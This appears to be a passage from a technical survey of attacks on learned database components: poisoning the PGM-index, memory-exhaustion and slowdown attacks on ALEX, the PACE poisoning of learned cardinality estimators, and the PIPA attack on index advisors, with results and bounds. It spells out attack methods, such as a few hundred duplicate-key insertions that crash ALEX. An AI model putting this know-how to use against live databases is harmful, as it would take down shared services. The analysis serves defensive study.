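The PGM-index looks like a natural answer to these attacks because no prediction may miss by more than ε positions, a limit its designer chooses. Marcus and colleagues describe how the database builds the index from the bottom up. It draws a line through the first keys and extends it for as long as every key stays within ε, then starts a new line. Each line is called a segment, and the method is designed to produce as few segments as possible. The database then repeats the process on the segments' starting keys, which form a much shorter list. According to *Using Learned Indexes to Improve Time Series Indexing Performance* (2023), it stops when a level consists of one line.

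A lookup starts at the top level, where the line predicts which segment to use on the level below. A short search corrects the prediction, and the process repeats on each level down to the records. With ε = 128, the last search covers at most 257 positions, which takes a binary search about eight or nine steps. *The PGM-index* (2019), which introduced the design, also guarantees a limit on the work a query takes. Manticore Search, an open-source search engine, and Infinity, an open-source database, use the structure.

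Poisoning still harms an index that limits its errors, because the index needs more segments to stay within the limit. Suppose ε is 1. One line is enough for the seven keys in the table above, because its largest error is 0.61. After the attacker inserts 33 and 34, the best single line misses by 1.26, so the index needs two segments, one for the keys from 1 to 34 and one for 37 and 39. Each segment takes up memory, and a longer list of segments makes lookups somewhat slower, partly because less of the index fits in the processor's cache.

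### The attack on the PGM-index

Sato and colleagues designed their attack to create as many segments as possible. They began with the maximum error of a single line and proved a rule like the one for squared error: some optimal attack places every poison key next to an existing key, directly or through a run of other poison keys. If the index accepts duplicates, putting all the poison keys on one existing value can be optimal. They therefore tried runs of consecutive numbers as poison keys. In 9,000 tests with 100 keys each, the best run was provably optimal in all but six and never worse than the step-by-step method.

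A long enough run of inserted keys can cut off a segment almost immediately. If ε = 128 and the attacker fills the 257 numbers directly after an existing key, these 258 keys occupy consecutive positions. A flat line can stay within 128 positions of only 257 of them, so the line has to slope upwards. By the time it reaches the next legitimate key, which may be billions of numbers away, it has climbed far past the right position, so the segment has to end before that key and covers only one legitimate key.

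Spending 257 keys on every segment would use up the budget too early, so the attack weighs the options as it moves through the table from left to right. For each segment, it tries ten run lengths between 0 and 257 and chooses the one with the lowest value of

C + θ × p

where C is the number of legitimate keys that the segment still covers, p is the number of poison keys spent, and θ is an estimate of how many legitimate keys one poison key could remove from a segment elsewhere. If the attack is spending its keys too quickly, it raises θ, which favours shorter runs. If it is spending them too slowly, it lowers θ.

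The researchers ran the attack on six standard datasets with ε = 128 and 10 percent extra keys. Amzn and Osmc contain 800 million keys each, and the other four contain 200 million each.

| Dataset | Segments before | Segments after | Growth | PGM-index after | B+-tree after | Slowdown of PGM lookups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amzn | 268,000 | 670,000 | 2.50× | 10.5 MB | 62.3 MB | 1.20× |
| Osmc | 668,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.51× | 15.7 MB | 62.3 MB | 1.12× |
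| Face | 256,000 | 374,000 | 1.46× | 5.9 MB | 15.6 MB | 1.02× |
| YCSB | 663 | 79,800 | 120× | 1.2 MB | 15.6 MB | 1.22× |
| Longitudes | 13,700 | 92,400 | 6.73× | 1.4 MB | 15.6 MB | 1.10× |
| Longlat | 58,100 | 138,000 | 2.37× | 2.2 MB | 15.6 MB | 1.01× |

Adding 10 percent more keys of any kind might enlarge an index, so the researchers repeated the test with random keys. The PGM-index then grew by at most 2 percent on five datasets and roughly doubled on YCSB, and lookups took at most 1.03 times as long. Random keys placed right next to existing ones did only slightly more damage: the index grew 2.42 times on YCSB and far less on the other datasets. Most of the attack's damage therefore comes from choosing the keys well, particularly from placing them in runs.

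The B+-tree, the other structure compared, grew by about 10 percent, in line with the number of keys, whether the added keys were random or carefully chosen. The poison keys barely changed its lookup times.

### Relative and absolute damage

The growth factors range from 1.46 to 120, mostly because the indexes had very different numbers of segments before the attack. On YCSB, the attacker inserted 20 million keys and gained about 79,000 segments, or one for every 250 keys. Adding a segment also took about 250 keys on Longlat, but only about 170 on Face. The attack was therefore most efficient on Face, where the growth factor was smallest. The growth factor on YCSB was 120 because its keys are so evenly spaced that 663 segments had been enough for 200 million of them.

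The same applies to the paper's most extreme figure. The keys designed for the PGM-index also enlarged PGM++, a newer relative, by 35,770 times on YCSB, from only about 50 bytes to 1.7 MB.

The memory damage is small in absolute terms. The poisoned PGM-index was still smaller than the B+-tree on every dataset, by a factor of almost 6 on Amzn and 13 on YCSB. On Amzn, the attack added about 6 MB to the index, whereas the 80 million inserted keys, at eight bytes each, take up 640 MB. An attacker who only wanted to fill the database's memory could insert almost any keys.

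The PGM-index had a smaller lead over the B+-tree in speed than in memory, and the attack removed almost all of it. On Amzn, a lookup took about 0.80 microseconds before the attack and 0.96 afterwards, compared with 0.95 for the B+-tree on the same poisoned keys. On YCSB, the time rose from 0.65 to 0.79 microseconds, compared with 0.80 for the B+-tree. After the attack, a company would still save memory by using the PGM-index instead of a B+-tree, but lookups would be about as fast with either.

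The attack also affected other learned indexes. FITing-Tree, an earlier index that also uses line segments, grew by up to 18.5 times. An RMI has a fixed size, but its lookups slowed by up to 1.40 times, much more than under the 2022 attack designed for it. ALEX grew by up to 129 times. However, Jue (2026), in *Poisoning Learned Index Structures*, used a different attack and found that poisoning before construction slowed ALEX's lookups by at most 1.03 times.

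The designer's choice of ε affects how sensitive the index is to the attack. On YCSB, the attack increased the number of segments by a factor of 11.6 with ε = 16 and 120 with ε = 128. A larger ε lets each segment cover more keys, which keeps the index small but gives the attacker longer segments to break up. On Face, where the keys are already irregular, the factor stayed near 1.45 for every ε.

### How much worse it could get

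A failed attack is weak evidence that an index is safe, since a better one might succeed. Sato and colleagues therefore also looked for an upper bound on the number of segments that any choice of inserted keys could produce.

The simplest bound is that each new key adds at most one segment. A key that falls between two segments can get its own, and if a key falls inside a segment, the database can split that segment at the new key. The bound holds whenever ε is at least 1/2, and some specially constructed sets of keys reach it. It is far too loose for real data, and on Amzn it would allow 80 million extra segments.

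The researchers obtained a tighter bound by tilting the game in the attacker's favour. They divide the keys into blocks, make the index use one fixed slope within each block, and let the attacker insert duplicates. Whatever the attacker can achieve under these rules is at least as much as they could achieve in reality. Under the same rules, one extra key can raise the maximum error by at most half a position, because the line can respond by moving up by half a position. If a stretch of keys currently has a maximum error of E, forcing a new segment within it therefore takes at least

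2 × (ε − E)

poison keys. With ε = 128, that is 256 keys for perfectly regular data and fewer for irregular data, where part of the permitted error is already in use. This probably explains why a new segment cost about 250 keys on YCSB and only 170 on Face. The researchers then calculate how many segments the attacker could afford in each block and divide the budget among the blocks in the most damaging way.

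On Amzn, the bound falls from 80 million segments to 1.23 million, while the attack produced 670,000. On every dataset and setting tested, the bound was at most 1.92 times the attack's result, so the attack achieved at least 52 percent of the worst possible outcome. The true share may be higher, since part of the gap may come from the generous rules rather than any weakness of the attack.

This bound is more useful to a defender than the attack itself. No attacker who adds 10 percent to the Face dataset can increase the number of segments by more than 2.60 times. For YCSB the limit is 196 times, which would still leave the index at only around 2 MB. The bound does not limit how much slower lookups become.

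### What the attacker needs

These results assume an attacker who knows every legitimate key. In the shop database, the access rule hides the other shops' keys from the attacker, who would have to guess them, for example from the way the victim numbers its orders. Knowing ε matters less, because the attack still works with a wrong value, though less well.

The attacker must also be able to choose the values of the new keys, and the numbers next to the legitimate keys must be unused, unless the index accepts duplicate keys. In a separate test on four datasets with repeated keys, inserting 10 percent duplicates with ε = 128 increased the number of segments by 2.67 to 36.1 times.

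The attack also requires all the poison keys to be in the table before the database builds the index. An attacker with an ordinary account could insert them and wait for the next rebuild, if there is one. But the victim keeps adding orders in the meantime, so the table may no longer match the one the attacker planned for.

Choosing the poison keys takes a manageable amount of computation. With ε = 128 and 10 percent extra keys, it took between 1 and 15 hours on a single computer with 64 GB of memory. The attacker has to do this only once for each target and can do it entirely on their own machine.

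The number of insertions is a bigger obstacle. In a table of 200 million orders, inserting 10 percent means adding 20 million rows from one account. With 1 percent, or 2 million rows, the PGM-index still had 15.5 times as many segments on YCSB, but only 1.10 times as many on Face.

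## Inserting data while the index is running

An online shop takes new orders all day, and its database cannot rebuild the index for each one. Some learned indexes therefore accept new keys while running, and reorganize parts of themselves when the keys no longer fit their models. An attacker can exploit this by inserting keys that force resource-intensive maintenance, without waiting for the next rebuild.

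Most of the research targets ALEX. In *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes*, Yang, Kornaropoulos and Cheng (2023) chose it because it was the first learned index to support updates and had ranked highly in benchmarks. An algorithmic complexity attack uses a small set of inputs to force a system into its worst-case use of time or memory. The best-known example fills a hash table with keys that all hash to the same bucket.

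### How ALEX makes room for new keys

ALEX is a tree with two kinds of node. Data nodes at the bottom hold the keys, and each covers a stretch of the key range. Internal nodes above them direct a search to the right data node. Every node contains a linear model, which is a straight line.

In a data node, the line predicts a key's slot in an array that ALEX deliberately leaves partly empty. A new key goes into its predicted slot. If that is slot 6, and slots 6, 7 and 8 are full, ALEX moves those three keys one slot to the right, filling the gap at slot 9, and puts the new key in slot 6. Later lookups for the moved keys start one slot too early, and an exponential search corrects the error.

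By default, ALEX expands a data node or splits it in two when the node is 80 percent full. To expand a node, it copies the keys to a larger array that starts out 60 percent full, so 800 keys in 1,000 slots would move to about 1,333 slots. To choose between expanding and splitting, ALEX counts the keys it has shifted and the search steps its lookups have taken, and compares this work with the amount it predicted when it created the node. If the work is far greater than predicted, ALEX treats this as a "catastrophic" event and splits the node.

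An internal node's array contains pointers to the nodes below. Suppose order numbers run from 0 to 1,023 and the array has two slots. The line is slot = key × 2/1,024, rounded down, so numbers below 512 lead to slot 0's data node and the rest to slot 1's. One multiplication finds the right child however many there are, whereas a B-tree node has to compare the key with the boundaries between its children.

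The drawback is that every slot must cover an equally wide range of keys. To split a data node that has only one slot, ALEX must double the parent's whole array. In this example, doubling would give four slots covering 256 numbers each, and two of them would point to the same unsplit node for numbers below 512.

### Splits that leave the keys together

When ALEX splits a data node, each new node gets half of the old node's range, but not necessarily half of its keys. Suppose an attacker inserts orders 512 to 519, and eight consecutive keys are enough to make a node too slow (in practice it takes hundreds). The eight keys lie at the left edge of the second node's range, so the first split moves them all into the new node for 512 to 767. That node is as slow as the old one, so ALEX splits it again.

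| Splits so far | Range of the node with the attacker's keys | Slots in the parent's array |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512–1,023 | 2 |
| 1 | 512–767 | 4 |
| 2 | 512–639 | 8 |
| 3 | 512–575 | 16 |
| 4 | 512–543 | 32 |
| 5 | 512–527 | 64 |
| 6 | 512–519 | 128 |
| 7 | 512–515 and 516–519 | 256 |

The seventh split finally separates the keys into two groups of four. By then the parent has 256 slots for only nine data nodes, and half of those slots point to the node for orders below 512. If the attacker had inserted orders 764 to 771 instead, the first split would have divided them evenly and the parent's array would have stopped growing at four slots.

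With real keys, the doubling can go on for much longer. An eight-byte key can take 2⁶⁴ values. Even if a node covers only a millionth of that range, ALEX could halve the node's range more than 30 times before dividing a run of a thousand consecutive keys at its edge. Thirty doublings multiply the size of an array by about a billion. ALEX limits each pointer array to 16 MB, or about two million pointers, but once an array reaches that limit, ALEX adds an internal node one level down and continues splitting there.

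A B-tree doesn't have this problem, because an overfull node passes half of its keys to a new node, whatever their values.

### Running the server out of memory

Schuster and colleagues used runs of consecutive keys to crash ALEX. Their attacker cannot see the tree and knows only a sample of 1,000 keys, which roughly shows where the data lies. The attacker picks a random point in the key range, inserts 10,000 consecutive keys just below it, and repeats this elsewhere until memory runs out.

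They report that memory use grew exponentially and that the index crashed within seconds.

The number of insertions this takes depends heavily on the data. Yang and colleagues reran the attack with the same settings on indexes that started with 10 million keys:

| Dataset | Consecutive keys inserted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YCSB | 1,024 | Out of memory on every machine, from 64 to 384 GB |
| Longlat | 2,069 | Out of memory on every machine |
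| Longitudes | 63 million | Out of memory with 64 GB |
| Longitudes | 116 million | Out of memory with 128 GB |
| Longitudes | 200 million | Levelled off at 244 GB on the two larger machines |
| Lognormal | 200 million | About 5 GB used |

On YCSB and Longlat, the crash came partway through the first run of 10,000 keys, but on the other two datasets the attack mostly failed. Yang and colleagues explain that the keys have to land in the leftmost data node below an internal node, and an attacker who cannot see the tree has to guess where that is. If the keys land elsewhere, the run may spill into a neighbouring node, or a split may divide the run and lower the cost, as intended. YCSB's evenly spaced keys need few data nodes, which probably makes a lucky guess more likely.

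Yang and colleagues made the attack work without luck by inserting the same key repeatedly. In their example, a data node for keys from 10 to 20 already contains 200 copies of key 13. The next copy pushes the node's cost over the threshold, and ALEX splits the range. The copies end up in the node for 10 to 15, then in the one for 12.5 to 15, then 12.5 to 13.75, and so on. No split can separate them, so the attack works anywhere in the key range. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the other keys.

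Between 423 and 692 insertions were enough to exhaust the memory of every machine on all four datasets. Extra memory only delays the crash, because the last insertion starts a series of splits that does not stop on its own. On a 256 GB machine, ALEX consumed about 0.84 GB per second, which fills the memory in roughly five minutes.

This makes the task much smaller for the attacker in the shared shop database. Poisoning an index before construction took millions of rows, even with a budget of 1 percent, while a shop could receive five hundred orders on a normal day. If the database runs out of memory, every shop on the machine goes down, including the attacker's.

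The duplicate-key attack works only if the index accepts duplicates. An index on order numbers can reject them, but one on order dates or prices has to accept them because many orders share a date or price. An attacker can insert consecutive keys instead, which works even if the index rejects duplicates, but those keys must be unused and must go into the right node.

### Forcing nodes to expand

Yang and colleagues also built two attacks that mainly exploit expansions. One of them wastes memory. A data node expands when it is 80 percent full, which leaves it only 60 percent full, so the attacker gains most by supplying the last few keys before an expansion. Large nodes gain the most free space but may need more keys before they expand. If the attacker can insert 100 keys and the largest node needs 120, expanding two smaller nodes that need 40 and 55 wastes more memory.

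This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items into a bag that can carry a limited weight. In its simplest form, the attacker chooses a set S of data nodes to solve

maximize Σ fᵢ over the nodes i in S, subject to Σ kᵢ ≤ B

Here kᵢ is the number of keys that node i needs before it expands, fᵢ is the free space it has afterwards, and B is the number of keys the attacker can insert. The researchers' full version also lets the attacker expand the same node several times.

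A white-box attacker can read these numbers from the index. A grey-box attacker knows only the approximate distribution of the keys, so they generate artificial keys from it, build a surrogate ALEX, and use the surrogate to plan the attack. On YCSB with 150 million keys, the grey-box attack did as much damage as the white-box one. It did much less damage on Longitudes and Longlat, because the artificial keys matched the real ones poorly.

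The white-box attack raised memory use by up to 31 percent compared with the same number of legitimate keys, although another passage of the paper gives 33 percent. With a budget of 1 percent of the keys, the increase was already 13 to 15 percent. A bigger budget could hardly have raised the maximum much further, because the density limits in ALEX that make this attack possible also cap the damage. A node uses 1.25 slots per key when it is 80 percent full and 1.67, a third more, when it is 60 percent full.

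The other attack slows ALEX down by inserting runs of 200 or 600 consecutive keys into the middle of the largest data node. A line cannot fit both such a run and the sparser keys around it, so operations on the node take more work until ALEX expands it. To expand the node, ALEX fits a new line and copies every key to a new array. The new line also fits badly, and the next run of keys causes another expansion.

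This attack produced the paper's most striking result, a 1,641-fold drop in throughput (requests completed per second), but on a modified version of ALEX. Yang and colleagues considered a simple fix for the memory crashes, in which ALEX responds to a catastrophic event by expanding the node instead of splitting it, and then attacked the fixed version. White-box and grey-box attacks reduced its throughput by a factor of 31 to 1,641 on a workload of half insertions and half lookups.

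On the original ALEX, the same workload ran 2.1 to 8.8 times slower, and a workload with 90 percent lookups ran up to 12 times slower. On the YCSB and Lognormal datasets, the original ran out of memory before the researchers could measure its speed. The 1,641-fold figure is therefore best read as evidence of a risk in the fix.

The attacker's insertions made up between 0.5 and 10 percent of 10 million requests, or 50,000 to a million keys. Knowing the tree helped the attacker. A black-box attacker, who inserts runs of keys at random points, slowed the modified ALEX by a factor of up to 11 on YCSB. But results on the other datasets were erratic, because their trees have many data nodes and a run could fall across more than one.

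### Random keys and a missing control

Jue compared attacks before construction with attacks on a running index, using the original ALEX for both. Poisoning before construction had almost no effect. Some of the poisoned indexes were faster than the clean ones, so the small slowdowns in the others are probably mostly noise.

To attack a running index, Jue started with up to a million keys, inserted up to 20 percent more in batches, and timed lookups of the original keys after each batch. Lookups became up to 2.8 times slower. The slowdown was greatest on the Lognormal dataset and a set of Wikipedia timestamps, and smallest on Facebook user IDs, where the new keys all fell into a narrow band of the sorted data.

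Jue tested two ways of choosing the keys. A white-box attacker found the largest data node and inserted keys next to its longest run of occupied slots. A black-box attacker inserted random numbers from the key range and ignored response times. The white-box attack had a slightly higher peak, but by the end the black-box attack had often done as much damage or more.

Perhaps ALEX is so easy to slow down that an attacker doesn't need to plan. But part of the slowdown might have nothing to do with an attack, since any index may get slower when it gains 20 percent more keys. An experimenter can separate these explanations by holding back some genuine keys, inserting them in the same way, and timing the lookups again. Jue includes such a control and concludes from it that the slowdown is adversarial, but reports only how the control keys were distributed, not how fast lookups were after inserting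 them. The control keys closely follow the original data, but that is expected of keys from the same source and doesn't show that ALEX stayed fast. The test on the running index also has no B-tree for comparison.

Luo, Xie and colleagues (2025) provide some of the missing evidence in *Understanding Robustness Issues of Updatable Learned Indexes*, although they were not studying attacks. They loaded 100 million keys into ALEX, inserted another 100 million from the same dataset in random order, and measured lookup throughput. When they instead built ALEX from all 200 million keys at once, throughput was at most about 13 percent higher across four datasets. Inserting genuine keys in random order therefore seems to do little harm, which makes it more likely that the random keys in Jue's experiment caused damage because they were distributed differently from the data. The comparison is indirect,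 since these indexes were at least 100 times larger than Jue's.

### Similar damage without an attacker

Genuine keys can do much more harm if they arrive in an awkward order. Luo and colleagues tested ALEX on the IDs of tweets about COVID-19. They loaded half the IDs, then inserted the other half, once shuffled and once sorted. Later lookups were 49 percent slower with sorted insertions, even though the index contained the same keys. ALEX had changed its structure about 272,000 times, 500 times as often as with shuffled insertions, without eliminating its models' errors. Sorted insertions are common because timestamps and automatically assigned order numbers arrive that way.

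Across all the tests, the gap between ALEX's best and worst lookup throughput reached 84 percent of its throughput in the standard test. For the B+-tree and another conventional index, the gap was never more than 10 percent.

A single extreme key could also slow lookups. Luo and colleagues built ALEX from the lowest part of a dataset plus one key near the top of the 64-bit range, then inserted the rest of the data. Lookup throughput dropped by up to 80 percent, and by more than half in over a fifth of the cases. ALEX normally has a special procedure for keys beyond its current maximum, but the extreme key had already stretched its range, so ALEX treated the new keys as ordinary ones and they crowded into the last node.

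An attacker might be able to copy this with one extremely high order number, if it is in the table when the database builds the index. New orders from the other shops would then cause the damage. Filtering out extreme values would stop this attack.

The memory problem can also occur without an attack. In one test on Facebook user IDs, ALEX used six times its normal memory and created about 100 million empty data nodes. A few IDs in that dataset are enormous and almost all the rest are small. Luo and colleagues infer that ALEX repeatedly halved a range whose keys were all at one end, much as it does when an attacker inserts keys there.

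They nevertheless dismiss the published attacks. In their view, algorithmic complexity attacks on ALEX work only with duplicate keys, and the index could easily prevent them by storing duplicates in a separate list outside the node's array. That would probably stop the duplicate-key attack, but not the runs of distinct keys that Schuster and colleagues used or the two attacks that force nodes to expand. The 100 million empty nodes in their own test also suggest that the underlying problem is broader than duplicates.

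### Why the results differ

The results of experiments on ALEX range from no measurable effect to a crash within seconds. Much of the variation comes from when the keys arrived, how large the index was and what the researchers measured.

| Experiment | Keys arrive | Legitimate keys at the start | Measure | Effect on the original ALEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachfischer and colleagues | Before construction | 1,000 | Lookup time | No significant change |
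| Jue | Before construction | Up to 100,000 | Lookup time | At most 1.03 times longer |
| Sato and colleagues | Before construction | 200 to 800 million | Index size | Up to 129 times larger |
| Jue | While running | Up to 1 million | Lookup time | Up to 2.8 times longer |
| Yang and colleagues, runs of keys | While running | 10 million | Throughput of all requests | 2.1 to 12 times lower, or out of memory |
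| Yang and colleagues, duplicates | While running | 10 million | Memory | Out of memory after 423 to 692 insertions |

Bachfischer and colleagues credited the gaps in ALEX's arrays for its resistance to data poisoned before the index was built. The small size of their test may also explain the result. A data node in ALEX can be as large as 16 MB, so their 1,000 keys could fit in a single node, leaving no tree to damage. Sato and colleagues used hundreds of millions of keys and found that poisoning greatly increased the index's size but not its lookup times. The two results are compatible, because an index can take up far more memory and still find each key quickly.

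The timing of insertions matters because ALEX builds its tree differently from how it maintains it. During construction, all the keys are available, including the attacker's, so ALEX can arrange the nodes to fit them. While running, it adjusts each overloaded node separately and rarely restructures the whole tree. Luo and colleagues found that the model at the root never changed after the initial load in 73 percent of their ALEX tests. Because the early structure stays in place even when it fits later keys poorly, an attacker can do damage through the order and place in which keys arrive. Rebuilding the index from the same table would probably undo much of the slowdown, even with all the attacker's keys still present.

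The two studies measured different things, which explains some of the gap between a slowdown of 2.8 times and one of 12. Jue finished inserting each batch before timing any lookups, which leaves out the time ALEX took to reorganize. Yang and colleagues mixed insertions and lookups in one stream, so every expansion delayed the requests behind it. Their indexes were also at least ten times larger, and larger nodes take longer to copy.

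It is less clear how far these results apply to other learned indexes, because the crashes depend on how ALEX halves the key range and doubles the parent's array. An index that adds keys differently may not share this weakness, but it may have others. LIPP, a later design, puts keys that collide into new nodes further down the tree. Luo and colleagues loaded LIPP with the 2 million smallest tweet IDs, then inserted the other 198 million in order. These all collided at the right-hand end of the root node, which left a deep, lopsided tree and LIPP's slowest lookups on that dataset.

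## Sending queries that the system learns from

An attacker with a read-only account cannot insert keys into an index. But if a model learns from past queries, as the shop database's cardinality estimator does, every query the attacker runs can become a training example.

Because the database counts the matching rows itself, the attacker cannot give these examples false labels. Few poisoning methods work under this restriction. According to *Learned Systems Security*, the vast majority of work on poisoning assumes that the attacker can change labels directly, and attacks on models that learn from rewards usually assume that the attacker can set the reward.

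### Correct examples that mislead a model

A correctly labelled example can still harm a model that cannot fit it without losing accuracy elsewhere. Suppose the shop database has a very simple estimator, whose only input is how many days back a query reaches. It forecasts a fixed number of rows per day, b, and the database chooses the b that gives the smallest squared error over the logged queries:

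b = Σ dᵢyᵢ / Σ dᵢ²

Here dᵢ is the number of days in query i and yᵢ is the number of rows it matched. The victim regularly asks for the orders from the last one, two or three days, which match 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 rows, so b is 1,000. The attacker, who has a busier shop, asks for their own orders from the last ten days, and the database correctly logs 67,000 rows. This raises b to 684,000/114 = 6,000.

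| Query | True rows | Forecast before | Forecast after | Q-error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim, 1 day | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 6 |
| Victim, 2 days | 2,000 | 2,000 | 12,000 | 6 |
| Victim, 3 days | 3,000 | 3,000 | 18,000 | 6 |
| Attacker, 10 days | 67,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 | 1.1 |

With the same 5,000-row threshold, all three of the victim's queries switch from the index to a scan of the whole table. The new fit is still an improvement by the estimator's own measure, total squared error. Over the four queries, that error is about an eighth of what it would be with b = 1,000, because the one large count affects it more than the three small ones do.

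A real estimator has more inputs, including the account, and a neural network could learn a separate rate for each shop. But such a network often updates in small steps on recent queries, and each step changes weights that also affect its forecasts for other queries. An attacker can therefore search for correct examples that most harm those other forecasts.

### How PACE chooses its queries

In *PACE*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built what they describe as the first poisoning attack on learned cardinality estimators. Some attackers harm an estimator by changing the stored rows, but theirs can only run queries. The attacker knows the names of the tables and columns, but not the type of model, its weights or its training queries. The attacker can get a query's true row count by running it as a COUNT query, and the model's estimate by running EXPLAIN.

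In PACE, the attacker first guesses the type of model the database uses. They train six candidates, including simple fully connected networks, recurrent networks and a linear regression, then run the same test queries on all six and on the database. The queries vary in how many columns they mention and how wide a range they cover. Each type of model has its own weaknesses. Recurrent networks, for example, take longer when a query mentions more columns. The attacker records the Q-errors and estimation times, and picks the candidate whose results best match the database's. In tests, this guess was right 87.5 percent of the time.

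Next, the attacker trains a surrogate of that type to match both the database's estimates and the true row counts. Matching the estimates helps the surrogate copy the target's peculiarities, and matching the true counts helps it copy the target on queries the attacker has not tried.

The attacker then uses the surrogate to plan the poison queries P. The goal is to

maximize Σ Q-error(f_w′(z), y) over a set of target queries

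where w′ stands for the model's weights after it has trained on P. Whenever the attacker changes P, w′ changes too, so they cannot simply optimize the queries against a fixed model. PACE uses a second neural network, the generator, which turns random numbers into valid queries by choosing the tables to join and the range for each column. It repeats three steps:

1. The generator produces a batch of queries, and the attacker obtains their true row counts.
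2. The surrogate takes one training step on the batch.
3. The attacker measures the updated surrogate's error on the target queries and adjusts the generator to increase it.

An attacker could more simply look for queries that the current model gets most wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the same generator and found that it raised the average Q-error only about half as much. Training on a query that the model gets badly wrong may improve the model, so the attacker has to consider how the model will perform after training.

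Finally, PACE keeps the poison queries similar to ordinary ones, in case the database excludes unusual queries from training. The attacker trains an anomaly detector to compress past queries and reconstruct them. The detector reconstructs unfamiliar queries poorly, and PACE adjusts the generator to avoid producing those. On one dataset, this made the poison queries 72 percent less abnormal by the researchers' measure and reduced the attack's effect by only 7.6 percent. But the detector requires a sample of past queries, which fits poorly with the assumption that the attacker cannot see the training queries.

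### What the attack achieved

The researchers trained each of six estimators on 10,000 queries, then updated it on 450 poison queries. They measured the Q-error on 1,000 test queries and the total running time of 20 queries that join several tables. The running times below exclude the linear regression.

| Dataset | Average growth in Q-error | Growth in running time |
|---|---|---|
| DMV (New York vehicle registrations) | 26× | Not reported |
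| IMDB (films) | 370× | 1.9 to 8.8× |
| TPC-H (a standard benchmark) | 138× | 4.0 to 8.9× |
| STATS (Stack Exchange) | 89× | 7.6 to 11.6× |

The paper's headline figures are a 178-fold loss of accuracy and a 10-fold loss of end-to-end performance. Both are somewhat higher than these results suggest. The four growth factors for Q-error average about 156, or 178 without STATS. Running times grew about sevenfold on average, and only two of the 15 combinations of dataset and estimator reached a factor of ten.

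In the paper's main example, the attack raised the mean Q-error from 11.1 to 2,658, a factor of about 240, and the running time from 560 to 2,412 seconds, a factor of 4.3. Running time again grew far less than the error, but a fourfold slowdown is still serious, and far larger than the slowdowns from poisoning an index before construction.

Choosing the queries carefully was essential, because random poison queries raised running times by at most 7 percent. The number of queries mattered less. One estimator's Q-error on IMDB grew 131-fold with 225 poison queries, 242-fold with 450, and only 266-fold with 1,800.

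The linear regression was the hardest to harm. On TPC-H, its 95th-percentile Q-error (the level that only the worst 5 percent of queries exceed) rose from 54 to 180, while one recurrent network's rose from 48 to about 11,000. Zhang and colleagues attribute the regression's resilience to its small number of parameters, which also makes it less accurate to begin with. The simple estimator in the shop example fared worse because the database refitted it from scratch on four queries, one of which was extreme.

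Two features of the experiments favour the attacker. First, the update uses only the 450 poison queries, which are about 5 percent of the size of the original training set. In a busy shop database, other shops' queries would make up most of each update and would probably dilute the poison. Second, PACE's formulas use the same test queries to plan the attack and to measure it, so the attacker has to know which queries to harm. An attacker who knew only roughly which queries the victim runs might do less damage.

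Later ordinary queries may also repair much of the damage to the model. In another test, the researchers alternated five rounds of ordinary training with five attacks. The attacks after the first raised the Q-error by a factor of 22.4 on average, but the errors were highest in the first round, so the damage did not build up from one round to the next.

Planning took between 3 minutes and about an hour, depending on the dataset, and the final update took less than two seconds. The count of 450 excludes the queries the attacker runs while planning. PACE needs true row counts for every batch the generator produces, and the database may log those queries too.

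### EXPLAIN as a view into the model

PACE relies on EXPLAIN to guess the type of model and to train the surrogate, so it needs a database that exposes its predictions. *Learned Systems Security* argues that attackers cannot directly apply surrogate methods to learned systems because they do not see the model's decisions. PACE is consistent with this argument, and shows how much an attacker can do when that part of the indirection is missing.

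Without EXPLAIN, the attacker would still have the true row counts, which the estimator is meant to reproduce. A surrogate trained only on these counts should therefore resemble the target wherever the target is accurate, but it would miss the target's particular errors.

Zhang and colleagues did not test an attacker without estimates, but three of their experiments suggest that a rougher surrogate could still work:

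- **Wrong type of model.** On DMV, a wrong guess weakened the attack by less than 10 percent on average and by 32 percent at worst.
- **Wrong size.** On IMDB, differences in the number or width of the network's layers weakened it by about 6 percent on average.
- **No true counts.** On DMV, a surrogate trained on both the estimates and the true counts made the attack 32 percent more effective than one trained on the estimates alone.

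The attack evidently works even with an inexact surrogate, and the true counts contribute a good deal. But every surrogate in these tests was trained on the database's estimates, so the results don't show how well the attack would work with true counts alone.

Hiding the estimates would probably also hinder an attacker, because random queries barely affected the estimators. Random keys often slowed ALEX as much as carefully chosen ones, so an attacker lost little by knowing nothing about that index. An attacker who can't see the estimates could recover some of the missing information by timing queries to detect changes of plan, but only slowly.

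### Poisoning an index advisor

Experiments on another learned component, the index advisor, come closer to testing what an attacker can do without seeing the model's output. An index advisor examines a workload and recommends which indexes to build. A database cannot have an index for every column, because each one takes up space and needs updating whenever the table changes. Conventional advisors follow fixed rules, while most learned ones use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out choices and adjusts itself to earn a higher reward. The reward is typically the reduction in the resources needed to run the workload.

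*Robustness of Updatable Learning-based Index Advisors against Poisoning Attack* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents PIPA, an attack on index advisors that retrain as workloads change. PIPA adds valid queries to the training workload, and the advisor measures their rewards correctly. The attacker doesn't know the model, the stored data or the normal workload, but can submit a workload and see which indexes the advisor recommends.

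PIPA uses this access to rank columns by how strongly the advisor prefers them. In each round, the attacker submits queries that indexes on certain columns would speed up, then records which indexes the advisor picks and how much they reduce the query cost. Columns whose indexes have reduced the cost little so far are more likely to be used in the next round, because the attacker knows least about them. PIPA generates the queries with a small language model trained to produce a query that benefits from a given set of indexes.

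The attacker then injects queries that benefit from columns near the middle of the ranking but not from the best column. The attacker avoids columns at the bottom because some advisors filter them out, and very poor results can prompt an advisor to keep searching. In one test, after an attack with low-ranked columns, an advisor called DQN at first earned a reward of at most 5, but it kept exploring and eventually found the best index. After an attack with mid-ranked columns, it stayed at a reward of about 10.

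Zheng and colleagues measure the damage as the share of the indexes' benefit that the attack destroys:

damage = (cost after attack − cost before) / (cost without indexes − cost before)

In the opening example, the advisor's indexes reduced the cost of a workload from 1,224,504 to 917,628. After the advisor retrained on data containing 1 percent poison queries, the cost with its new indexes was 1,101,153, which is 20 percent more than before the attack. The damage, measured as the share of the original reduction that was lost, is 183,525/306,876, or about 0.6. Valid queries from a general-purpose query generator had no effect.

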